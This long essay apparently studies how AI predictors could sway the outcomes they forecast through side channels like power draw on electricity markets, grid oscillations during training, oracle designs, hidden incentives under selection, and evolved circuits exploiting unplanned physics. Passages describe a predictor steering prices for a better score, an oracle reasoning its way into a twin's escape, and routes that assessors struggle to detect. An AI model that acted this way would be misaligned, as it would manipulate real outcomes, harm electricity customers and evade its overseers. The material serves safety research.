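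Power can also vary when the amount of work stays the same. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) found that the power an NVIDIA A100 drew while multiplying matrices varied by up to 67% with the numbers in them, even though the matrix size and algorithm were fixed. According to a review of this evidence in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), matrices filled with a fixed value drew the least power, and matrices of random values drew the most and ran about 4% slower. Another group described in the review found power differences of nearly 40% with no change in running time. A working predictor doesn't multiply matrices full of identical numbers, so its power probably varies less.

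Software can even set the load directly. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes how engineers running a cluster of roughly 100 megawatts fill dips in power with dummy calculations. These can draw nearly 800 watts on each accelerator while slowing the real work by less than 3%. Across 100,000 accelerators, they would add about 80 megawatts of demand without changing any answer. The engineers wrote the program to steady the load, but a program could use the same method to vary the load in other ways.

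### A predictor that moves the price it predicts

A predictor can move a price only if it runs on a very large scale, because a single question uses too little energy. Thinking about an AIME problem takes an extra 135 kilojoules, or 37.5 watt-hours, which a 10-watt bulb uses in under four hours.

Suppose a predictor answers 10 million questions of this difficulty every hour at one site in Texas. At the measured energy per problem, it draws 495 megawatts without thinking and 870 with it, a difference of 375 megawatts. A site that large is plausible. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), campuses for training AI now range from 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts, and some 2-gigawatt facilities are already partly running.

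Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled the effect of new data centres on the Texas grid. Adding 5 gigawatts raised the average wholesale price by $4.10 to $4.60 per megawatt-hour, depending on location, if generation and transmission expanded to serve the load. If the effect is proportional, adding 375 megawatts would raise the price by about 33 cents per megawatt-hour.

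Suppose one of the questions is what the average electricity price will be over the next hour. If all the predictor's answers were short, the price would be either $30 or $50, with equal probability. After giving its forecast, the predictor continues to answer other questions. Its inputs include live prices, so it can infer whether the average is heading toward $30 or $50.

| Length of the other answers | Price in a cheap hour | Price in an expensive hour | Best forecast | Expected reward, −(F − o)² |
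|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | $30.00 | $50.00 | $40.00 | −100 |
| Always long | $30.33 | $50.33 | $40.33 | −100 |
| Long in cheap hours, short in expensive ones | $30.33 | $50.00 | $40.17 | −96.7 |

Always thinking at length raises the price but earns nothing, because the best forecast rises with it. Switching earns just over 3% because it brings the two possible prices closer together.

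The gain grows with the load the predictor controls. Pan, Alexakis and Konstantinou (2026), in *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap*, simulated data-centre operators in Texas who move computing jobs between sites and hours to save on electricity. The largest hourly change in demand at any one site rose from about 0.19 gigawatts when the operators ignored prices to 1.60 gigawatts when they responded to them. At the price response used in the table, a swing that large is worth about $1.40, which would improve the expected reward to −86.5.

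Pan and colleagues also let prices respond, in a simulation of 48 sites across the United States. At one location in Texas, so much computing moved into hours with near-zero prices that those prices rose to about $10 per megawatt-hour. A battery there could then earn a third less per week by buying low and selling high. These are upper bounds, since the simulated operators could pause and move jobs for free and whole fleets acted at once. But copies of one predictor at many sites might well act at once too.

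The simulated operators were trying only to save money, but they used more power when it was cheap and so narrowed the range of prices, roughly as the last row of the table describes. An assessor who saw this pattern in a real predictor's load couldn't tell from that alone whether it came from a sensible cost-saving rule or from something that improves the forecasts.

### Where a small load has a large effect

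The 33 cents is an average over a season, on a grid that has had time to expand. The effect in a particular hour, with a fixed set of power plants, can be far larger. The US Energy Information Administration's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) holds generating capacity fixed and assumes that demand in the main data-centre regions grows 50% faster than forecast. In this scenario, the 2027 price per megawatt-hour is $37 (79%) higher in Texas, but only $2.60 (4%) higher in the region run by PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. Texas has few connections to neighbouring grids, so it has to run its most expensive generators in late summer, when demand peaks and the wind drops.

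Location also matters. When Zhou and colleagues added 5 gigawatts near Houston without building anything new, the grid failed to supply 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand over the season. When they added the same amount near Childress, behind weak transmission lines, the shortfall was 18,700 gigawatt-hours. Even half a gigawatt there left 496 gigawatt-hours unserved.

Prices can also change abruptly when a generator reaches its capacity limit, as Brenner, Roald and Amin (2025) showed in *Strategic Data Center Load Shifting*. A large consumer with computing in several regions can therefore gain by moving load to a more expensive region, if this triggers a price drop elsewhere. The market is then an amplifying receiver, because a small change in load near the limit has a large effect in a known direction.

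Near such a limit, a predictor wouldn't need live prices. Suppose the price is $40 in 99% of hours and $5,000, the cap on offers in the Texas market, in the other 1%. The variance is then about 243,600. If the predictor used less power when supply was tight, and this cut the chance of a spike to 0.9%, the variance would fall by about a tenth, to 219,400. This would also save customers money, but the score would reward the predictor only for making the price more predictable.

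### Swings during training

Training changes load much faster than answering questions does, because thousands of GPUs calculate together and then all wait while they exchange results. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a training job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 while communicating, and can switch between the two within milliseconds. A fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10 to 20 megawatts a minute.

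These swings mostly average out in an hourly price, but they could matter to a predictor of power failures or of the grid's frequency. In large grids, generators in distant regions naturally oscillate against each other, and a load that rises and falls at the same rate can amplify the oscillation. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) analyses how training can do this. In *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), each training step takes one to ten seconds, so the load varies mainly at 0.1 to 1 cycle per second, within the range of those natural oscillations. With 100,000 GPUs, the load swings by 66.7 megawatts.

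This satisfies the third condition, because the length of a training step depends on choices such as how much data each step processes. A small change could bring the load into or out of resonance with the grid. Some evidence comes from outside simulations. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) reports that grid monitoring has linked AI data centres to oscillations near one cycle per second. The paper treats answering questions as too intermittent and small in scale to affect the grid much, so the concern applies mainly while a predictor is in training.

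### Fixed effects and effects the predictor can vary

Some of the largest known effects of data centres on prices don't depend on what the computers do. Utility Dive (2026), a trade publication, reported an estimate by PJM's independent market monitor that data centres accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour of the region's wholesale price from January to July 2026, or 9% of the total. The effect came through the capacity market, which pays generators in advance to be available. The estimate includes data centres that PJM expects but that aren't finished, so part of the effect comes from computers that haven't run yet.

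A predictor of PJM's prices should account for such an effect, just as it would for a new steelworks. Doing so gives it no way to steer the price, because the payment is the same whether its answers are long or short. The part it can vary is also small compared with the whole system. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives PJM's forecast peak summer demand as 156 gigawatts, so the 375 megawatts in the example would be about a quarter of one percent of that.

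An assessor should therefore be wary of using headline figures about data centres and electricity as evidence that a predictor can influence prices. To estimate that influence, the assessor should multiply the difference in load between the lightest and heaviest computations the predictor could perform by how much the local price changes per unit of load in the relevant hour.

However, whether an effect is fixed depends on the options being compared. Neither a model that always draws 500 megawatts nor a larger one that always draws 900 can vary its load. But a developer who tries both and keeps the one with the better score is choosing between two loads, which may have led to different prices.

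## Whether planning or training would find a route

A predictor can improve its score through a side channel that changes the outcome, but something still has to select the computations that use the channel. Planning can select them if the predictor uses a model of the world to work out where each computation would lead. Training can select them without this foresight, because it strengthens whatever computations happened to score well. A gap in the predictor's model can therefore prevent planning from finding a route that training could still find.

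### Planning in a model that lacks the route

A planner uses its model to compare the expected scores of its options. In the profit example, patterns A and B both lead to the answer 50, but B worries investors and makes the profit easier to predict. If the planner's model has no arrow from the computation to the profit, A and B have the same expected score, and the planner chooses between them on other grounds, such as speed. It may still run B and affect the profit, but that effect won't make it choose B more often.

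*Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (SilentCal, 2018) proposes creating this gap on purpose. An epiphenomenon is a by-product with no effects of its own. The proposed oracle is certain that nothing it does can affect the world it observes or its own internal state. It still writes correct answers because writing them is its goal.

The idea uses a known flaw in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI cannot conclude that dropping an anvil on its own hardware would stop it from working, so it might eventually drop one. SilentCal argued that an oracle, unlike an agent with tools, has few ways to destroy itself and no strong reason to look for one.

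Suppose the oracle needs a calculation that is too long for its hardware, and its activity accidentally takes over computers around the world, which do the calculation and send back the result. An ordinary planner could learn from this that taking over computers works. The epiphenomenal oracle cannot attribute the result to anything it did, so it has to explain the result some other way.

A commenter asked how this differed from Armstrong's counterfactual oracle. SilentCal replied that the counterfactual oracle's goal doesn't constrain how it arrives at its answer. The counterfactual design therefore addresses unsafe answers but not side channels. Likewise, its proof doesn't hold when the computation has its own arrow to the outcome.

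### The imagined twin

When the result of the long calculation arrives, the oracle's most natural explanation is that the world contains another AI just like it, which does have a physical body. The oracle could work out what hardware this twin runs on and how it might escape, and still expect the same actions to be useless for itself.

SilentCal's main worry was that the oracle might cooperate with the twin. Identical programs with identical inputs make the same choice, so an oracle might reason that if it tries to escape, the twin will too. It might then carry out the steps of an escape to help the twin. The twin is really the oracle itself, so the escape would succeed. AI researchers call such cooperation acausal because neither party causally influences the other.

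SilentCal's answer was to rely on causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only the effects of its own actions. The epiphenomenal oracle expects its own escape attempt to use computing time and have no effect. It would prefer that the twin make the attempt, but the twin would reason the same way, so neither would try.

This works only if the oracle reasons causally. In an essay on how oracles generalise from their training, Rubi and Johannes point out that training may not distinguish causal reasoners from acausal ones. A clever acausal reasoner would give the same answers as a causal one on every training example, then give different answers later when it had something to gain. Rubi and Johannes hope that causal reasoning is the default but offer no way to ensure it.

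SilentCal admitted two further limits. The oracle and its imagined twin would still settle on whichever forecast would be most accurate once published, such as the self-fulfilling 10.5 in the simulated economy, so the design would need a separate safeguard for its answers. The design also fails completely for any system that tries things at random and repeats whatever gets results, because such a system can use a route without representing it. Even a planner with the right gap might write a helper program that works by trial and error, and the helper could find routes that the planner's model rules out. SilentCal thought this a bigger danger than the one raised by another commenter, Matthew Barnett, that an AI with a false picture of the world might do more damage if it ever got out.

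### Leaving the predictor out of its own model

A related proposal is to give the predictor a detailed model of the world with nothing marked as "me" or "my action". Rubi and Johannes cite Steve Byrnes's argument that an AI unaware that it can affect the world is considerably easier to keep from doing harm. Such a self-unaware oracle could know about computers, AI companies and even the machine it runs on, which it would model like any other machine. It would have no link between the computation it is performing and the machine in its model. Operators could ask it for the least improbable story in which scientists cure a disease within ten years, then try the cure in the story.

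Nobody knows how to guarantee that the link is missing. A developer who searches a vast space of models for the best fit to the data does not decide what the chosen model contains. If the data include traces of the predictor's own hardware, as they would if a race condition affected its inputs, a model that represents the hardware may fit better. Rubi and Johannes think censoring the data would be very hard, because a system might infer its own existence from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions.

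They contrast this with the counterfactual oracle, whose model of the world and of itself can be perfectly accurate, because only its objective refers to a world where nobody reads the answer. This kind of objective is much easier to train. But the predictor's model then includes its own influence, and its safety depends on that information never being useful to it.

Selection can also still shape a predictor that is unaware of itself, just as bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without any concept of themselves. If companies close down prediction projects that do badly and copy the ones that do well, habits that help a project survive will spread. For elaborate escapes, selection is arguably much less dangerous than foresight, because it can only strengthen what some version has already produced by chance, whereas a planner can go straight to an escape that nobody has tried. That argument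 applies less to routes like the electricity price, which a predictor whose answers vary in length will hit by chance all the time.

### Asking about a world the predictor cannot affect

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which sets out the Scientist AI proposal, includes the AI's separation from the world in the question itself. Operators can ask what would happen if the AI's output were deleted, and can also stipulate that the AI is disconnected from its surroundings. For questions about designing experiments, the paper suggests modelling the AI's computations as external to the hypothetical world. That would exclude the effects of running time and heat, which deleting the output does not.

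But a premise doesn't constrain the answer if the data rule it out. The probability of Y given X is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and every answer satisfies the training objective equally well. The paper warns that a predictor with a hidden goal could then pick whichever answer had the most useful effects. The premise that an output was deleted avoids this problem because the data allow deletions. A premise that the computation was harmless risks it, because the data don't allow a computer to work for four hours without drawing any power. The premise that nobody switched the computer on is at least consistent.

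A premise also determines only what the answer is about. The machine computing it runs in the real world and draws power, so SilentCal's objection to the counterfactual oracle applies here too.

Under the proposal, the Scientist AI also keeps no memory between queries, which may help more with side channels. It cannot try a pattern of computation in one query, observe the result and repeat the pattern in a later query. Training can still do something similar, because it uses results from many queries to adjust the predictor's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

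### The answer term and the world term

Most training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, a score for which lower is better. The direction of each step comes from the gradient, which lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter. If the predictor influences the outcome, its parameters affect the expected loss in two ways.

Write θ for the parameters, o_θ for the answer, ℓ(F, o_θ) for the loss when the outcome is F, and p_θ(F) for the probability of F when a predictor with parameters θ is running. The expected loss is the sum of p_θ(F) ℓ(F, o_θ) over all outcomes, and the product rule splits its gradient into

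Σ p_θ(F) ∇ℓ(F, o_θ) + Σ ℓ(F, o_θ) ∇p_θ(F).

The left-hand sum, the answer term, changes the answer while keeping the chances of each outcome fixed. The right-hand sum, the world term, changes those chances with the answer fixed, and covers every route from the parameters to the outcome, including those through readers, technicians and power grids.

Suppose a single parameter t gradually shifts the computation from pattern A to pattern B without changing the answer, so that the profit is 50 + (10 − t) or 50 − (10 − t) million. The expected squared error is (10 − t)², and its derivative at t = 0 is −20, all of which comes from the world term.

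Supervised learning on recorded outcomes leaves the world term out. The training program takes a stored profit, say 60, and differentiates (60 − o_θ)². It treats the 60 as a constant, and t doesn't change the answer, so the derivative with respect to t is zero. This holds even if an earlier version of the predictor helped to bring about the recorded 60. Retraining on fresh outcomes does not restore the missing term. If repeated retraining converges, it reaches what *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) calls a stable point, where the model is the best one for the data it brings about. A predictor trained this way learns to allow for its own side effects, but the gradient does not reward changing them.

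Some researchers regard the missing term as a defect. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) showed that earlier methods generally converge to a suboptimal point, and introduced performative gradient descent, which estimates the whole gradient. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) extends the approach, and explains that the 2021 method uses past updates to estimate how the data shift when the model changes.

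This would be a serious mistake for a predictor that is supposed to be cut off from the outcome. An estimate based on history cannot distinguish shifts that people caused by reading the answers from shifts that the computer caused by running longer. Developers who adopted such a method to gain accuracy would be training the predictor to use every route it had, including routes nobody had listed. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with the model redeployed as it learns, has a safety advantage here because, as *SPRINT* (2025) notes, it needs no explicit knowledge of how the model shifts the data.

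### A training objective without consequences

Bengio and colleagues make the split part of the design in their 2026 work on the Scientist AI. The predictor learns to forecast what would follow if the system released a particular answer, much as it would forecast the effects of any other intervention. The protection comes from how the predictor learns rather than from keeping it ignorant of its influence.

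In one suggested construction, part of the objective fits explanations to past data, and another part works out what those explanations imply about the future. A stop-gradient between them passes a number forward but makes the training program treat it as a constant. The predictor can therefore use its beliefs about the past to forecast consequences, but errors in those forecasts cannot change the beliefs. *AI Safety* (2026) summarises the intended result as a predictor that can forecast how an action might change the world but gains nothing in training by causing the change.

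The mathematics treats a predictor as a function from queries to probabilities. Two programs that give the same probabilities at different speeds are therefore the same predictor, and the objective scores them equally. In this respect the design handles side channels well, as long as the developers don't also choose between programs on other grounds, such as live performance.

They also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of loss before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that the share is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. For example, if one predictor in 100 makes a given error, the errors are independent, and the harm takes 10,000 of them, the probability that a predictor makes them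 all is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

That argument is weaker for side channels, because a tendency to compute for longer in certain conditions requires no such coordination. This tendency might be quite common among untrained predictors. Protection would have to come from the rule that consequences never enter training, and Bengio and colleagues say their formal version of this rule is difficult to test from a predictor's behaviour.

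### Learning from sampled tokens

Reinforcement learning needs only a reward for what the model did, with no correct answer to compare it with. In a policy-gradient method, a language model writes a series of tokens, choosing each at random according to its current probabilities, and then receives a reward R. The training program changes the parameters in the direction

R × Σ ∇ log π_θ(token),

where π_θ(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token it chose. On average, this makes tokens more likely if higher rewards follow them. The formula takes no account of how the tokens raised the reward. They might have improved the answer, or they might have kept the computer busy for longer.

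Suppose the predictor writes a long chain of reasoning half the time and a short one otherwise, and reaches the same answer either way. The technician notices the long runs, so their expected reward is −81 and that of the short runs is −100. If p is the probability of a long run, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of a long run is

p(1 − p)(−81 + 100) = 0.25 × 19 = 4.75.

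It is positive, so training makes long runs more common. An observer would see a model learning to think for longer, which developers usually want.

A policy gradient doesn't account for every effect of the parameters. Two sets of parameters might produce the same tokens with the same probabilities but make the processor draw different amounts of power. If the power draw affects the outcome, the reward changes, but the policy gradient formula has no term for that effect of the parameters.

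### Choosing between whole versions

Evolutionary methods compare the total scores of different versions of a system and make more copies of the better ones. Those scores include the effects of power draw, heat, memory use and anything else that differs between versions, so selection can follow the whole gradient without calculating it. Evolved circuits and reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, show that such a process can find routes nobody planned.

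Developers do the same whenever they choose between trained models by their live results. For example, a company might leave out the world term by training its predictor only on recorded outcomes, then bring the term back by keeping, each quarter, whichever of five versions forecast best in the market.

The table shows what each method can reinforce, assuming that it uses outcomes that respond to the predictor unless the row says otherwise.

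| Method | Better answers | Effects of the sampled tokens on the outcome, including running time | Other effects of the parameters on the outcome, such as power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning on recorded outcomes | Yes | No | No |
| Policy gradient | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evolution, population-based training, developers' choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any of these, on settled outcomes | Yes | No | No |

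### Scoring only settled outcomes

A settled outcome is one that was fixed and recorded before the predictor ran. If a company closed its books in March and the operators ask in April what its profit was, nothing the computer does can change the answer. The probabilities p_θ(F) then don't depend on θ, and the world term is zero. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes this as the extreme case in which the data have zero sensitivity to the model, as in classical supervised learning.

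The argument depends only on the order of events, so it covers side channels that nobody has discovered. It also applies to every method in the table, including evolution, which cannot select for influence over an outcome that none of the versions could influence.

The recorded outcome is still exposed, because some computer has to store it while the predictor runs. A predictor that could flip bits in that computer's memory might change the record to match its answer. It might also find a way to read the record, for example through a shared cache, and it would then score well by looking up the outcome instead of predicting it. The calculation of the score is also exposed, because it takes place after the predictor has run, so a route from the predictor to the scoring program could still raise the score.

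Selecting among models after training can reward effects on the world even when training did not. Developers who score a model only on settled outcomes during training may later keep the version whose live forecasts came true, or the one whose customers renewed their subscriptions.

Even if all of these were secure, training on settled outcomes would neither reward nor penalize influence. Rubi and Johannes explain that historical data contain no examples in which the oracle's answer affects the outcome. A predictor that would take its influence into account and one that would ignore it can therefore do equally well in training. The same is true of a predictor that tries only to be accurate when it answers and one that would later act to make its old forecasts come true if it had the chance.

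They do give a reason to expect the harmless versions. A predictor that chooses its report to maximise a score must first estimate the probabilities, then calculate which report would score best. Reporting the estimates directly takes fewer steps and earns the same score in training, so training may favour it. This argument from the simplicity of the program is plausible, but they present no experiment. If a predictor did learn to plan, its use of a side channel would depend on its model of the world, and a model trained on human text would probably include the fact that computers use electricity.

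### Two tests for hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether changing the training method can make a system start influencing its own data. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the system would not learn that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience. A change in training can reveal a hidden incentive even when the performance measure stays the same.

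They combined ordinary learning with population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number and removes the expected squared error on the first, which would otherwise equal the first number's variance. This lowers the total expected error if that variance is more than 0.25.

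Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by predicting close to zero. The split gradient implies this result, since the reduction in loss is in the world term. Population-based training often failed when the population was large and copying was frequent. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner that predicts above 0.5, and frequent copying lets it spread.

The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. If it cooperated last time, it now gets 0 for cooperating and ½ for defecting. If it defected last time, it gets −1 for cooperating and −½ for defecting. Defecting always raises the present reward by ½ and lowers the next one by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to count only the present reward, so it should always defect.

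Agents trained by policy gradient alone defected. When population-based training was added, many learned to cooperate, even when the copying took place after every step and so had no longer a time horizon than the agents did. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to score 0, while a habitual defector scores −½. Selection favours the cooperator because of a benefit that its earlier behaviour created.

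To separate this mechanism from ordinary long-term optimisation, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient learner that maximised total reward over an interval. This learner produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

They also tried Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The agent learned only from the present reward, with no selection between learners, yet in 10 of 30 runs it ended up mostly cooperating. Because it tended to repeat its last action, its estimates mixed up the effect of an action with the effect of the previous one. These runs started with an artificial memory of defecting and a first step that treated the previous move as cooperation. Without this setup, the agent learned to defect in every run.

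For side channels, the selection experiments are more worrying than the Q-learning result. Both tests used a route through the system's answers or actions, not through hardware. But population-based training copied learners based only on their scores, so it would have worked the same way if the benefit had come through a power cable.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner there gets the benefit, so the first gains less of an advantage. Context swapping brought failures close to the ordinary level in both tests, although with 10 learners and copying after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. It also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation. It can't be used for a predictor of one national electricity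 price, because there is no second copy of the market.

### The recommender simulation and its rerun

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a service that recommends news articles to ten types of user. Users become more interested in the topics they see, and users who like their recommendations visit more often. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which of ten kinds of article a user will click. In each of 20 trials, they trained 20 recommenders with and without population-based training. The population-based training selected for accuracy every ten steps.

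Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the users change faster. The users' interests moved further from where they began, and within a few hundred steps the audience had usually narrowed to a single type of user.

Part of this could follow from better predictions, because an accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, those trained with selection caused less change than the others, and above 60% they caused more. This suggests that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the revealed incentive, so it is not very reassuring when a weak model doesn't exploit it.

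Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in users when combined with population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment drift apart, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another.

Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation with 100 random seeds to test their path-specific objective. They applied the correction to the score that decided which recommenders to copy, and compared their three ways of estimating users' tastes: freezing them, applying a rule for how they drift, and simulating them under a default policy of random recommendations.

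All three slowed the drift in tastes by similar amounts. They kept accuracy close to that of the uncorrected system and added less than 15% to the training time. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Context swapping looked effective early on because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and led to more drift. Accuracy stayed below 25%, well below the 60% at which Krueger and colleagues saw the incentive take effect. The two papers may measure accuracy differently, so the sizes of their effects may not be comparable.

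The rerun supports correcting the score used for selection as well as the loss used for learning. It worked because the researchers knew which variable to protect and could simulate it. Correcting a profit predictor's score for the effect of its readers would not remove the effect of the technician.

### How many runs it takes to notice

An assessor might hope to catch a predictor using a side channel by comparing it with a version that doesn't. If d is the true difference between their average scores, in standard deviations of a single score, the number of runs needed for each version is about

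n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, n is about 157,000. Halving the difference would quadruple the number of runs needed.

The gain in the electricity example would be somewhat easier to detect. Switching between long and short answers improved the expected reward from −100 to −96.7. If prices followed a normal distribution with a variance of 100, individual squared errors would have a standard deviation of about 141, so the gain would be 0.023 standard deviations. Detecting it would take about 29,000 hourly forecasts from each version, or more than three years' worth.

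Selection can act on much less evidence, because it doesn't require confidence about which version is better. Suppose developers try two versions 1,000 times each and keep the one with the higher average. If one has a true advantage of 0.01 standard deviations, they will keep it about 59% of the time. A statistical test on the same data would detect the difference only about 6% of the time, barely more often than it gives false alarms. This small bias can accumulate over many rounds of selection, but it would do so slowly, since most versions also differ in ordinary accuracy, often by far more than 0.01 standard deviations.

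Testers normally need fewer runs if they give both versions the same questions, because an unusually hard question then counts against both. This works badly for detecting influence, because each hour has only one electricity price, which responds to whichever version is running. If the testers use recorded prices, both versions can face the same hours, but the test can't detect any influence because the prices no longer respond to either version.

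## Experiments in which search found routes nobody had planned

Methods that select whole systems by their scores can strengthen side effects that no designer anticipated. The clearest physical examples come from hardware evolution, in which researchers breed electronic circuits instead of designing them. Machine learning has produced more recent examples, mostly in software.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

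*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes circuits that Thompson bred in the 1990s on a reconfigurable chip with a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Bits in the chip's memory set what each cell computes and which of its four neighbours it takes inputs from. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner, so a string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, specified a whole circuit.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz square wave from a 10-kilohertz one, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this trivial, but Thompson allowed neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the slower wave takes a millisecond to repeat. The circuit therefore had to measure intervals roughly 100,000 times longer than the delays of its own parts, which many people thought was impossible.

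The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each tone. The score was the difference between the averages for the two frequencies. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 by combining high-scoring strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. At five seconds per circuit, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

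The best of the first 50 circuits output a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best circuit was more or less copying its input to its output, and by generation 650 it had begun to respond differently to the tones. The last stray pulses disappeared at around generation 4,100. In between, the circuits produced output waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that normally settles at one of two voltages, but the score didn't require this, and the circuits also used the voltages in between.

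Earlier attempts failed because they scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements earned nothing. Thompson also had to give the two tones weights that differed by about 0.7%. With equal weights, a quirk of the voltage measurement gave some credit to circuits that merely copied their input, and the search got stuck on them.

### Cells with no path to the output

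The wiring diagram of the final circuit works like a causal graph, with cells as nodes and wires as arrows. Thompson traced every chain of wires that led to the output and removed everything else, which left about half of the diagram. To be cautious, he assumed that every input to a cell could affect the cell's output, even if the cell's function should have ignored that input. According to the diagram, none of the removed cells could affect the circuit's output.

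Thompson tested which of the circuit's 100 cells it needed. A program picked a cell at random, froze its output at 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program unfroze the cell; otherwise it left the cell frozen and picked another. The circuit needed 32 cells, including several that had no path to the output.

Freezing one of these unconnected cells made the circuit perform much worse, even though no other cell used its output. Signals between other cells did pass through it, but on separate wires. Freezing the others had milder effects, such as unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their immediate neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, but didn't find out which.

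The path test from *Agent Incentives*, applied to the wiring diagram, implies that changing these cells could not improve the score. The search still favoured settings that depended on them, because it scored the chip itself and did not use the diagram. The diagram showed the wires accurately but left out the other ways that neighbouring pieces of silicon affect each other. Designers can usually ignore these effects because they build circuits that don't depend on them.

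Thompson also nearly missed some of the effects. Freezing any one of certain cells in the top-left corner lowered the score too little for the program to detect, but the damage was noticeable once it had frozen all of them. In these cases Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change, looking for rare errors. Someone who tests a predictor's side channels one at a time could likewise dismiss several weak routes that matter in combination.

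### Heat, cold and other chips

Without a clock, the circuit could time the waves only by the physical properties of its parts, which change with temperature. During the search the chip's case stayed within about five degrees of 31°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones began to pulse to the wrong voltage.

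Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The previously best circuit scored about 7% lower there. Another circuit came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found an even stronger dependence on a modern chip. They evolved a circuit that pulsed at a chosen frequency and loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. On two of them it produced nothing, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. The circuit recovered once the chip cooled.

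A predictor that came to depend on a quirk of one machine would probably lose the benefit when its operators moved it to another. Thompson proposed to evolve more robust circuits by scoring each one on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit couldn't succeed by relying on one chip's peculiarities. Testing across machines would not stop a predictor from relying on an effect that all of them share, such as the extra electricity that longer answers use on every GPU.

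### The evolved radio

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a similar search in which the circuits used things outside the circuit board. Layzell built a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in almost any arrangement. The goal was a steady oscillation at 25 kilohertz without capacitors, the components that normally set an oscillator's timing. In 10 of 20 runs, the search produced a circuit that oscillated within 1% of the target frequency.

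Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output signal, even noise, to give the search somewhere to start. Some circuits then scored well without oscillating stably, apparently by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

The printed tracks on the circuit board served as the radio's aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which made the input sensitive enough to respond to very faint signals. Layzell had included the tracks and switches only to connect the transistors. In many of these circuits, the output voltage also rose when somebody's hand came close.

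In earlier experiments, Layzell's circuits came to depend on the oscilloscope measuring them, which gave current a path to ground. The circuits stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains. Once reloaded, these oscillators worked with the iron on or off, but only if the program set the switches in the original order. They seem to have needed a starting condition, such as a leftover charge, that only this order produced.

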